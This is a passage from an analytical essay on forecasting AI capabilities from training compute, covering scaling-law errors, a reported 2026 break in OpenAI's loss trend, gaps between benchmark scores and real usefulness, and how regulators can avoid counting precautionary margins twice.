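A forecaster in 2021 who expected everyone to keep following the 2020 advice from Kaplan's team would have underestimated what a given amount of compute could achieve. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the error in that advice partly to the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the parameters at each step. Kaplan's team had used a learning-rate schedule of the same length for every run, so they estimated the results of training on less text from losses partway through a long schedule. This made training on less text look worse than it was.

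In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the newer formula and got different constants. They calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would require more than 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. A regulator who based a safety margin on the published intervals would make it much too small.

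The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on text from the company's own codebase by fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The actual loss was very close to the prediction. The small models used the same methods as GPT-4, so OpenAI did not have to account for algorithmic progress, as an outsider predicting a competitor's model two years ahead would.

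### The break in OpenAI's loss trend

A forecast can miss badly when methods and budgets change, as OpenAI's figures of November 2026 show. Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, and Cotra and Denain at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

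A forecaster who had extended the old line for the nine months from February to November would have expected loss to fall by about 0.017, while the new line gives a fall of 0.117. The forecast loss would have been too high by about 0.10, more than three times the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. At the old rate, OpenAI would not have reached the November level until the middle of 2031.

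The size of the break depends on the fit. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR estimates a fourfold to tenfold acceleration. If the old rate stays at 0.022, the error by November would be between 0.05 and 0.15.

Cotra and Denain plotted loss against release date rather than compute, so the break in the trend does not show that a scaling law failed. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models with far more compute, a forecaster who knew the amounts might have predicted the drop. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

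gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, thinks the break has a fairly ordinary explanation that METR should have included. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply that research and its unused computing power in a few quick steps. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another very large run, since outsiders usually estimate that such runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

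If gw is right, averaging over the slow and fast periods together is more informative. Two years at the old rate and nine months at the new one give a total fall of about 0.16, or 0.06 a year. That is still faster than the old trend, but by far less than a factor of seven. Anthropic's data fit this account reasonably well. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because OpenAI's curve had been rather flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

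Some of the break could also come from the measurement. thezvi mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artifact, and considers this possible but doubtful. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. It is also unclear whether the figures account for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens with GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 90. If a new method splits the same passage into 90 tokens and the model predicts it equally well overall, the average rises to 1.00. If uncorrected, such a change would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the old trend look flatter than it was.

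The explanation matters for the next forecast. Loss will fall by another 0.156 by November 2027 if the fast rate continues, but by only 0.022 if OpenAI has used up its stored research and returns to the old rate. In the second case, a forecaster who responded to the last error by extrapolating the fast rate would overestimate the fall in loss by about 0.13.

### Sudden abilities and benchmark scores

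Even if forecasters could predict a model's loss perfectly, they would still have the harder problem of predicting what the model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at about 10^23 FLOP, so the compute at which the ability appeared differed between the two model families by a factor of about five.

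Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly with model size. They also produced similar jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

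This is good evidence that many abilities that seem sudden result from steady improvement, but it is of limited help to someone worried about danger. If an attack fails unless all 20 of its steps are correct, the all-or-nothing rule is the relevant one, and small errors in the forecast for each step become larger errors in the forecast for the whole attack. A seemingly precise forecast of 96% to 98% success per step implies a 44% to 67% chance of completing all 20.

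Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because a model gets credit only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than every wrong one. The right answer's probability may rise from 25% to 35%, and the model will still fail the question if a wrong answer has risen to 40%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probabilities the model will give the wrong answers, which its average loss does not reveal.

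Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) used models from 11 families to test forecasts across one order of magnitude in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a group of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. A regulator usually cares about a particular dangerous task, so the larger figure is more relevant. Eighteen points could easily be the difference between a model that rarely succeeds and one that succeeds often enough to be useful.

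Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) were more successful in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used about 100 existing models instead of training new ones, and found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into these factors. This let them predict several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests. But forecasting from compute still requires knowing how efficient the new family will be, and before training starts that is largely a guess about algorithmic progress.

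*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results for 46 tasks and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably with scale. Minor changes to the experiment, such as the text used to measure loss, could change the trend completely. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most one thousandth of its compute, and the forecast was accurate for most difficulty levels. However, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems, and it did very well on another task where larger models had been doing worse.

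None of these tests shows a consistent bias. They mostly show wide errors in both directions, which calls for a wider predictive distribution.

### Nearly equal loss, very different capability

A forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have underestimated how far OpenAI's reasoning model o3 outperformed GPT-4o. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that lead to reinforcement learning.

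Anyone who tracked only the loss would have missed the entire 22-point gain, which was large compared with what pretraining was adding at the time. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a 22-point gain would require the loss to fall by about 0.062, or nearly three years of progress at OpenAI's pre-2026 pace.

thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, was the exception. thezvi also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

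In 2026 the error seems to have gone the other way. If 0.028 of loss is worth 10 points, OpenAI's fall of 0.117 should have brought 42 points in nine months. That would be a clear acceleration, but Techkoll reports that METR found no break at that time in either the Epoch index or its own METR Capability Index. A forecaster who trusted the relation between loss and capability would have been far too low about o3 and probably too high about the models of 2026. (A line through two models is a weak basis for any forecast, but METR also thought it reasonable to expect a break in the capability indexes.)

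On December 5, 2026, three METR researchers suggested that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which reasoning models generate to work through a problem before answering. The capability indexes let models use tokens flexibly, so a model that uses them well can score higher with hardly any change in loss. OpenAI's gains may have come mostly from better token use in some years and mostly from pretraining in others, which would keep the total fairly steady. The researchers present this as only one possible explanation, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

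### Why forecasts from training compute alone tend to run low

Algorithmic progress is the most general reason compute-based forecasts have erred, because it makes old curves out of date. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of its rate from 3 to 60 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree closely. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at a fourfold gain each year, and a team led by Gundlach estimated about threefold from the falling price of open models.

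The difference becomes very large within two years. The table applies these rates to a run of 10^25 FLOP, using the invented scaling law from the beginning, which gave that run a loss of 1.75:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent compute with the old methods after two years | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 1.75 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 1.70 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^28 | 1.61 |

A forecaster who uses a two-year-old curve will be wrong by about one order of magnitude of compute if the yearly gain is threefold, and by more than three and a half orders of magnitude if it is 60-fold.

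Part of the disagreement comes from what people measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's publicly known model design with each year's best public text, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss. With 10^19 FLOP, better text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better model design a 3.7-fold increase. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they were worth about a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

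That is below even the lowest of the estimates Barnett cites, but the experiment covered only pretraining with public methods and used about one millionth of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run. Many improvements matter more in larger runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The design might save 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but be equivalent to having four times the compute at 10^25. Patel and Han make a similar point about their own results, since much of the research on model design aimed to make larger runs possible at all. They also think that careful selection of text may help small models more than large ones, so a small experiment could either understate or overstate the gains in larger runs.

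Post-training is another reason for low forecasts. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that three of four measures of capability had accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, when developers were using more reinforcement learning and letting models produce more reasoning before answering. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. A forecast from compute may therefore be much too low for one kind of task and about right for another.

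In a later comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it came from the same reinforcement learning gain that OpenAI had seen earlier. If so, each company had a single speedup, and a forecaster who expects another every year or so will overestimate progress. But a forecaster who had extended either company's old trend would have underestimated progress by a growing amount. After one year, the error would have equaled a year of progress at the old rate.

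Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the model. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and a program can check each answer. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 65%, so the user can usually get a correct answer with no increase in training compute. Barnett warns that using more compute this way could raise models to dangerous levels of capability. This is expensive for very long tasks, however, so a forecaster has to consider who would use the model and what they could afford.

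All of these omissions tend to make a forecast too low, because a developer will rarely choose a worse method than the one it already has.

### Benchmark gains and practical usefulness

Forecasts of practical usefulness have often been too high instead. In a randomized trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 tasks from their own projects and allowed AI on about half. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that the programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but took 19% longer with it. The models already scored very highly on programming benchmarks.

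*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same criticism of forecasts about longer tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for AI use inside OpenAI and Google, taken from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google document on Gemini 4. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, was 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

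A ratio of 33 means that a model estimated to handle 33-hour tasks based on benchmarks would be estimated to handle one-hour tasks based on the company's experience. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and an automatic check, while real research tasks are messier. The two figures also measure different things, because the company's figure depends on which tasks employees give an AI agent and how much they explain, and these habits may change more slowly than the models do. The ratio probably reflects both real overestimation and some mismatch between the measures, but it is hard to determine how much of each.

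The evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models do speed up software developers, unlike those of early 2025, but it also raised doubts about this kind of trial. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. These findings could both be true if models are getting more useful every year while their benchmark scores rise even faster.

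Measurement is getting harder, according to the rest of the title of a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) that begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Forecasters therefore have to be clear about what they are forecasting. Forecasts of benchmark scores from training compute have tended to be too low, while forecasts of usefulness from benchmark scores have tended to be too high. In forecasts of usefulness from compute, the two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. Forecasts of danger call for the same caution, because a high score on written virology questions may exaggerate how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

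### Likely errors and costly errors

People who want forecasters to "err on the side of caution" often confuse how common underestimates are with how much harm they do. If underestimates are more common than overestimates, the forecast is at fault, and the forecaster should correct it for every reader. Any greater harm from underestimates depends on the reader's situation, so it should change the reader's decision.

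Suppose a forecaster's past forecasts were too low by an average of 8 points on a capability index, and the errors varied around that average with a standard deviation of 6. The forecaster's method now predicts that a new model will score 150, and a regulator is concerned about scores above 165. If the forecaster ignores the bias and the distribution is normal, the chance of such a score is about 0.6%. After adding 8 points, the forecast is 158 and the chance is about 12%. The cost ratio determines what the regulator should do:

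| | Cost ratio 1 (cutoff 50%) | Cost ratio 9 (cutoff 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecast (0.6%) | Exempt | Exempt |
| Corrected forecast (12%) | Exempt | Examine |

A regulator with a cost ratio of 9 who used the uncorrected forecast would exempt a model that should have been examined, even with the right cutoff. With equal costs, the correction doesn't change the regulator's decision, but it is still needed because an investor who relied on the uncorrected forecast of 150 instead of the corrected 158 might build too small a data center.

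The two facts can also point in opposite directions. For a ban with a ratio of 0.5, overestimates do more harm than underestimates, and the cutoff is 67%. The forecaster should still raise the forecast from 150 to 158, and the regulator should decide against the ban, because 12% is far below the cutoff. A regulator who deliberately left the forecast low because bans are expensive would make the same choice this time but give everyone else a worse estimate.

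Correcting for past bias can overshoot. The published misses are few, and most involve the same companies and the same shift to reasoning models, so they are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent errors would be. A forecaster who assumes algorithmic progress of 60 times a year when the true rate is 3 will overestimate effective compute by a factor of 20 after one year. The size of the correction should also depend on the forecast. Developers have a good record when they extrapolate from their own recent runs to one more model, and such forecasts may need hardly any adjustment, while an outsider's forecast from a two-year-old curve and a FLOP figure probably needs a large one.

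## Where caution enters a forecast and how it can be counted twice

A forecaster who leaves it to the regulator to weigh the consequences of error still has to decide which data to use, how to extrapolate from them and what to publish. The evidence often doesn't settle these choices, and each one raises or lowers the forecast. If the forecaster resolves every doubt in favor of caution and the regulator then adds a safety margin, they have counted the same consequences twice.

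The table lists six choices made when forecasting capability from training compute. Options in the middle column make an overestimate of capability more likely, and those in the right column make an underestimate more likely.

| Choice | Raises the forecast | Lowers the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Models to include | Only the best model at each level of compute | Every model, including badly trained ones |
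| Curve to fit | One that keeps rising at the recent pace | One that levels off |
| Benchmark | Short written questions | A long practical task with no partial credit |
| Testers' effort | Many attempts, good tools, extra training | One attempt with a plain prompt |
| Algorithmic progress | Fast | Slow or none |
| Figure to publish | The top of the range | The bottom of the range |

Suppose three models trained with 10^25 FLOP score 120, 130 and 150 on a capability index. A forecaster who averages the scores will predict 133 for the next model trained with that much compute, and one who uses only the best score will predict 150. The higher figure suits a regulator who worries about the leading developer, but it will usually be too high for other developers' models.

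The right amount of effort in testing also depends on who will use the model. Suppose it breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts with a plain prompt, and in 40% after testers give it better tools and train it on similar problems. The 5% figure underestimates what a patient criminal group could do with the model, while the 40% figure overestimates what it would do for someone who types a single request.

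Choosing a benchmark involves a further assumption about what its score means. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out three conditions that together justify treating a score as an estimate of performance on new questions of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the model, the questions must be independent samples from one population, and there must be enough questions. Any broader conclusion needs more assumptions, for example that skill on a virology quiz carries over to a laboratory.

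### The choices in Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, first published in 2023, forecasts when developers will be able to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As a test, Epoch AI asks whether a model can write scientific papers that a human judge can't reliably tell from an expert's. The calculation has four steps:

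1. A scaling law predicts the model's loss. The reducible part of the loss measures how far the model's text still differs from human text.
2. As that part shrinks, an ideal judge has to read more text to tell the two apart.
3. A human judge needs more text than an ideal one, so Epoch AI multiplies the amount by a "slowdown factor".
4. The compute requirement is the level at which a human judge would need about as much text as the chosen standard demands.

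Epoch AI then compares this requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress.

An internal poll supplied the standard in step 4, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and also the slowdown factor, with a median of 53. Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Both matter a great deal. Under the scaling law's exponents, the amount of text a judge needs grows only as compute to the power of 0.15, so demanding ten times as much text raises the compute requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The poll's 15th and 85th percentiles for the slowdown factor were about 10 and 290, and moving from one to the other changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. (These figures leave out Epoch AI's later adjustments, which reduce them.)

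Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tested how such choices affect the date. Its version of the model gave a median of 2033. Raising the standard tenfold, roughly from one convincing paper to ten, moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones moved it to 2076. In a related version of the code, replacing the original Chinchilla constants with those Besiroglu's team fitted to the same experiments lowered the median compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and brought the date forward from 2054 to 2044.

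The choice of which models to include affects the spending projection. In October 2023, Epoch AI switched from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant runs. Its range for yearly growth in spending rose from 34–91% to 146–246%, which raises the forecast of what AI can do by a given year. For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI began with research on image recognition, where efficiency had improved by 0.24 to 0.78 orders of magnitude a year. Over two years, the low end of that range is equivalent to a threefold increase in compute and the high end to a 35-fold increase. Another multiplier, again from a poll, adjusts the rate for the difference between image recognition and transformative AI. The effort testers put in does not affect the forecast, because Epoch AI works from the loss and does not test finished models.

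Epoch AI regards the resulting requirement as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating human writing. An upper bound on the compute required tends to underestimate what a given amount of compute can do, even though it sounds cautious. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each value's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. This reasoning supports lowering the estimates but doesn't determine by how much. Multiplying by four-sevenths instead would give 10^29.

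The published forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. Someone could quote 2025 to alarm an audience or 2084 to reassure it. Epoch AI gives technical reasons for its choices and warns that the output is not its authors' all-things-considered view. But a choice made for technical reasons can still make one kind of error more likely.

### The same dispute about climate models

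The philosopher Eric Winsberg, partly in work with Justin Biddle, argues that climate scientists cannot keep social values out of their probabilities. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. Climate scientists derive probabilities of future warming from the spread of results across today's models.
2. That spread depends on past choices, such as which physical process to add to a model next.
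3. Scientific reasons often fail to settle these choices, and social values fill the gap.
4. Nobody can work out how each choice affected the results and correct for it.
5. The probabilities therefore unavoidably reflect social values.

Step 4 makes this argument different from Douglas's argument about rats. A toxicologist who knows that a test gives many false positives can allow for that when assigning a probability, but a climate scientist inherits decades of other people's choices, and the effect of each choice depends on the others.

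Parker accepts that modelers have many open choices but replies that they often decide by convenience. A team may add a process to its model because it already has the code, or because a leading laboratory has done so. Majszak (2025) adds that scientists also draw on tacit knowledge and intuition. Parker also notes that climate scientists can report ranges wide enough to absorb most of the effect of these choices. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that warming would "likely" (with a probability of at least about 66%) fall between 40% below and 60% above the models' average. A different modeling choice would change a precise probability but might well leave that judgment unchanged. Parker concludes that Winsberg exaggerates the influence of values, though neither reply shows that values have no influence.

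Whether modelers made a choice for convenience matters when judging if they were biased, but it matters less to someone who relies on the forecast. A developer that uses a biology quiz because the software is ready has no hidden motive, yet the quiz results may still overstate the danger. Wider ranges help more, but they also lead to a larger safety margin, so a forecaster who widens a range beyond what the evidence supports in order to be safe is adding caution too.

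Winsberg's step 4 applies only partly to AI. The Direct Approach has few enough parts that outsiders could change the inputs and recalculate the date, which nobody can easily do with a large climate model. Choices in the tests that supply a forecaster's data are much harder to undo. A regulator who receives only a success rate can't work out what it would have been with better tools or a different grading rule.

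Scientists may also underpredict out of professional habit. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), reviewed comparisons of past climate projections with what happened and found that scientists had underpredicted more often than overpredicted. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it partly to norms of restraint, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one.

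They also describe what can happen to scientists who do sound an alarm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

The evidence for a general habit is suggestive but limited. The comparisons cover few quantities, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred, while its later temperature projections were about right. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, a climate researcher rejected the stronger claim that the field had completely underestimated the problem. The low forecasts of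 AI capability do not show that AI forecasters have the same habit, since overlooked algorithmic progress is enough to explain many of those forecasts.

### How caution compounds

To Brysse and colleagues, a cautious prediction is the less alarming one, but American regulators of cancer risks have used the word in the opposite sense. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), describe how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for a "plausible upper bound" on each risk. Its assessors often assumed that factories ran at full capacity and, for some estimates, that a person spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign tumors in laboratory animals along with malignant ones.

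Each assumption may look prudent alone, but the exaggerations multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser calculate that if a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each one at twice its expected value, their estimate will be 32 times the expected value of the risk. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, gives the general rule that if an assessor sets every independent factor at the same high percentile, their product will be at a higher percentile still.

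The same thing can happen when a regulator sets a compute threshold. Suppose one expert estimates that dangerous capability takes 10^27.5 FLOP with today's methods. A second expects better training methods to reduce this by one order of magnitude, and a third expects better post-training to reduce it by another half an order of magnitude. Together, their best estimates imply that dangerous capability starts at 10^26 FLOP. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The regulator's cost ratio is 9, so the threshold should be at the 10% quantile.

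If three experts make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.5 × √3 = 0.87 rather than 1.5. The correct margin for the 10% point of the total is therefore 1.28 × 0.87 = 1.11 orders of magnitude. But if each expert privately moves to their own cautious 10% point, each shifts their estimate by 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64, for a total of 1.92. A regulator who mistakes the result for a best estimate will then shift it by another 1.11.

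| Where people add caution | Margin | Threshold (FLOP) | Chance that danger begins below it | Implied cost ratio | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 10^26 | 50% | 1 | 3.45 |
| Once, at the end | 1.11 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 10% | 9 | 1.52 |
| In each of the three steps | 1.92 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3% | 75 | 1.96 |
| In each step and again at the end | 3.03 | 9 × 10^22 | 0.02% | 4,300 | 3.03 |

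The last column uses the regulator's true ratio of 9, with one unit for each order of magnitude by which the threshold is too low. Adding caution in all three steps means acting on roughly the 1% quantile, as if an underestimate were 75 times as bad as an overestimate. If the regulator also adds a margin, the policy does almost as badly as one with no margin, even though everyone involved has acted prudently.

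These figures depend on the errors being independent. If one unexpected discovery would make all three estimates wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the standard deviation of the total would be 1.5, and the right margin would be 1.92, the same as the total the three experts added. Real errors are probably partly correlated, because the same researchers often improve both training and post-training. The experts can't work out the right total margin separately, because it depends on how their errors are related.

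Uneven caution also distorts priorities. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that it can leave the public less safe, because regulators spend money on the risks that assessors exaggerated most. Suppose biology experts add caution at three steps and cybersecurity experts add it once. The biological risk will look larger even if the two are equal, and the regulator may assign more staff to it.

### Applying the cost ratio once

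To avoid counting caution twice, each expert can report a best estimate with its full uncertainty, list the assumptions behind it, and say whether any doubtful choice raises or lowers it. Someone then combines the estimates, allowing for errors they share, and the regulator applies the cost ratio once to the resulting distribution. Nichols and Zeckhauser defend a similar separation between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. The separation makes it harder for officials to adjust the science to suit a policy, and for scientists to present a policy choice as a fact.

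In practice, readers want one number. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that the EPA's senior officials usually got only the upper bound, and rarely saw the range of plausible estimates or even the most likely one. In 2006 guidance quoted by the National Academies, the US Office of Management and Budget called for a range whenever an agency describes a risk in numbers. Someone still has to choose a figure from the range, but the choice is visible.

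A published distribution may also not match what anyone believes. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran Epoch AI's model on forecasts from participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. With inputs from forecasters with strong records, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When surveyed directly, these forecasters said 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Either the direct answers were badly wrong or the model combines the inputs in a way the participants would reject. Parker describes a similar problem in climate science, where researchers sometimes publish probabilities that they would not fully "own". A regulator who applies a cost ratio to such a distribution will get a precise threshold that doesn't reflect anyone's judgment.

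Testers also have to make some choices before the regulator sees anything. They can keep a model's answers so that others can regrade them by a stricter rule, but once their access has ended, they can't find out what the model would have done with another month of effort. *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter on Jeffrey's ideal of reporting probabilities, concludes that the ideal is achievable where choices of method add little uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the results. Its author thinks climate science fails this test. Forecasts of the loss of a developer's next model, based on the developer's own recent runs, may come close to passing, but forecasts of dangerous capability seem much less likely to pass.

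### Who should set the cost ratio

One good reason to let forecasters set the ratio is that they know where the doubtful choices are. They will also have to make some of those choices before anyone else is involved, and on Douglas's view they are responsible for the foreseeable harm. But a forecaster who builds in one ratio imposes it on every reader, including those who fear the opposite mistake. Errors also have personal consequences for forecasters. After the ozone affair, a NASA scientist had more to fear personally from a false alarm than from a missed danger, regardless of which would have been worse for the public.

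A developer knows better than anyone what security and delay would cost, and it can act before a law exists. If an error would hurt only the company, such as building a model that customers don't want, the company should choose the ratio. The case for letting it choose is much weaker when outsiders bear the harm, because the company's ratio may then be far below society's, as in the earlier example (0.25 against 24). A developer can also influence the forecast less visibly by choosing the benchmark or how much effort its testers make.

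In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) raise a related concern about who defines human-level AI. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work", while other definitions require physical tasks such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A forecaster who leaves out physical tasks may predict an earlier date without disagreeing about any fact. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such definitions involve values, but they object to large companies alone choosing them and want a more democratic process. The same objection applies to letting large companies alone choose the cost ratio.

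A public body can consider everyone's losses, and voters or courts can hold it to account. It may reasonably set default assumptions where the science is unsettled. The National Academies record that some members of a committee on the EPA wanted the agency to choose defaults that were scientifically plausible and protective of public health. Such defaults are at least public, but they still compound unless someone checks their combined effect.

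Government agencies are slow, they depend on developers for much of their information, and their officials may expect more blame for a disaster than for benefits that never arrived. Agencies can also fail to follow their own decisions. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the EPA decided that no more than 5–10% of the people exposed at a cleaned-up waste site should face a risk above its goal, and then issued instructions for calculating risk that did not match that decision.

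Even so, a public body has the best claim to set the ratio when the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision, because it is the only one of the three that those people can hold to account. It can state its ratio before the forecasters begin, so that they know which error matters more when they make a choice that nobody can undo later. If it doesn't, forecasters can report results under two different ratios. A developer that must decide how to guard a model before any regulator has set a ratio is still using one, and it can publish the number so that others can object to it.

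## Precautionary arguments for low compute thresholds

A regulator needs a probability to apply a cost ratio, and for dangerous AI capabilities that probability may be missing or hard to trust. The precautionary principle, popularly "better safe than sorry", is a family of rules for such cases. A regulator following these rules considers how bad the worst outcome could be, rather than weighting each possible loss by its probability, and acts against that outcome without waiting for a reliable estimate.

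The simplest formal version is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A close relative, minimax regret, compares each loss with the smallest loss possible in the same circumstances and keeps the largest gap as small as it can. The two can disagree. Take the earlier example in which a model with dangerous capability X would do $1 billion of harm, a report costs $100,000 and prevents 5% of it, and a ban costs $600 million and prevents 90%. The total losses, in millions of dollars, are:

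| | Model has X | Model lacks X | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Report | 950.1 | 0.1 | 950.1 | 250.1 |
| Ban | 700 | 600 | 700 | 600 |

A regulator who follows maximin would ban the model, and one who follows minimax regret would ask for a report. Neither rule requires a probability. If the chance of X were 10%, a regulator minimizing expected cost would also choose the report, because its expected cost is $95 million, compared with $100 million for no duty and $610 million for the ban. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists philosophers and economists who have defended each rule as the right interpretation of precaution.

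Maximin is hard to accept without restrictions, because a regulator who follows it would choose the ban even if the chance of X were one in a million. Most of the philosophical work is about when it is reasonable to focus so heavily on the worst case.

### Weak and strong versions

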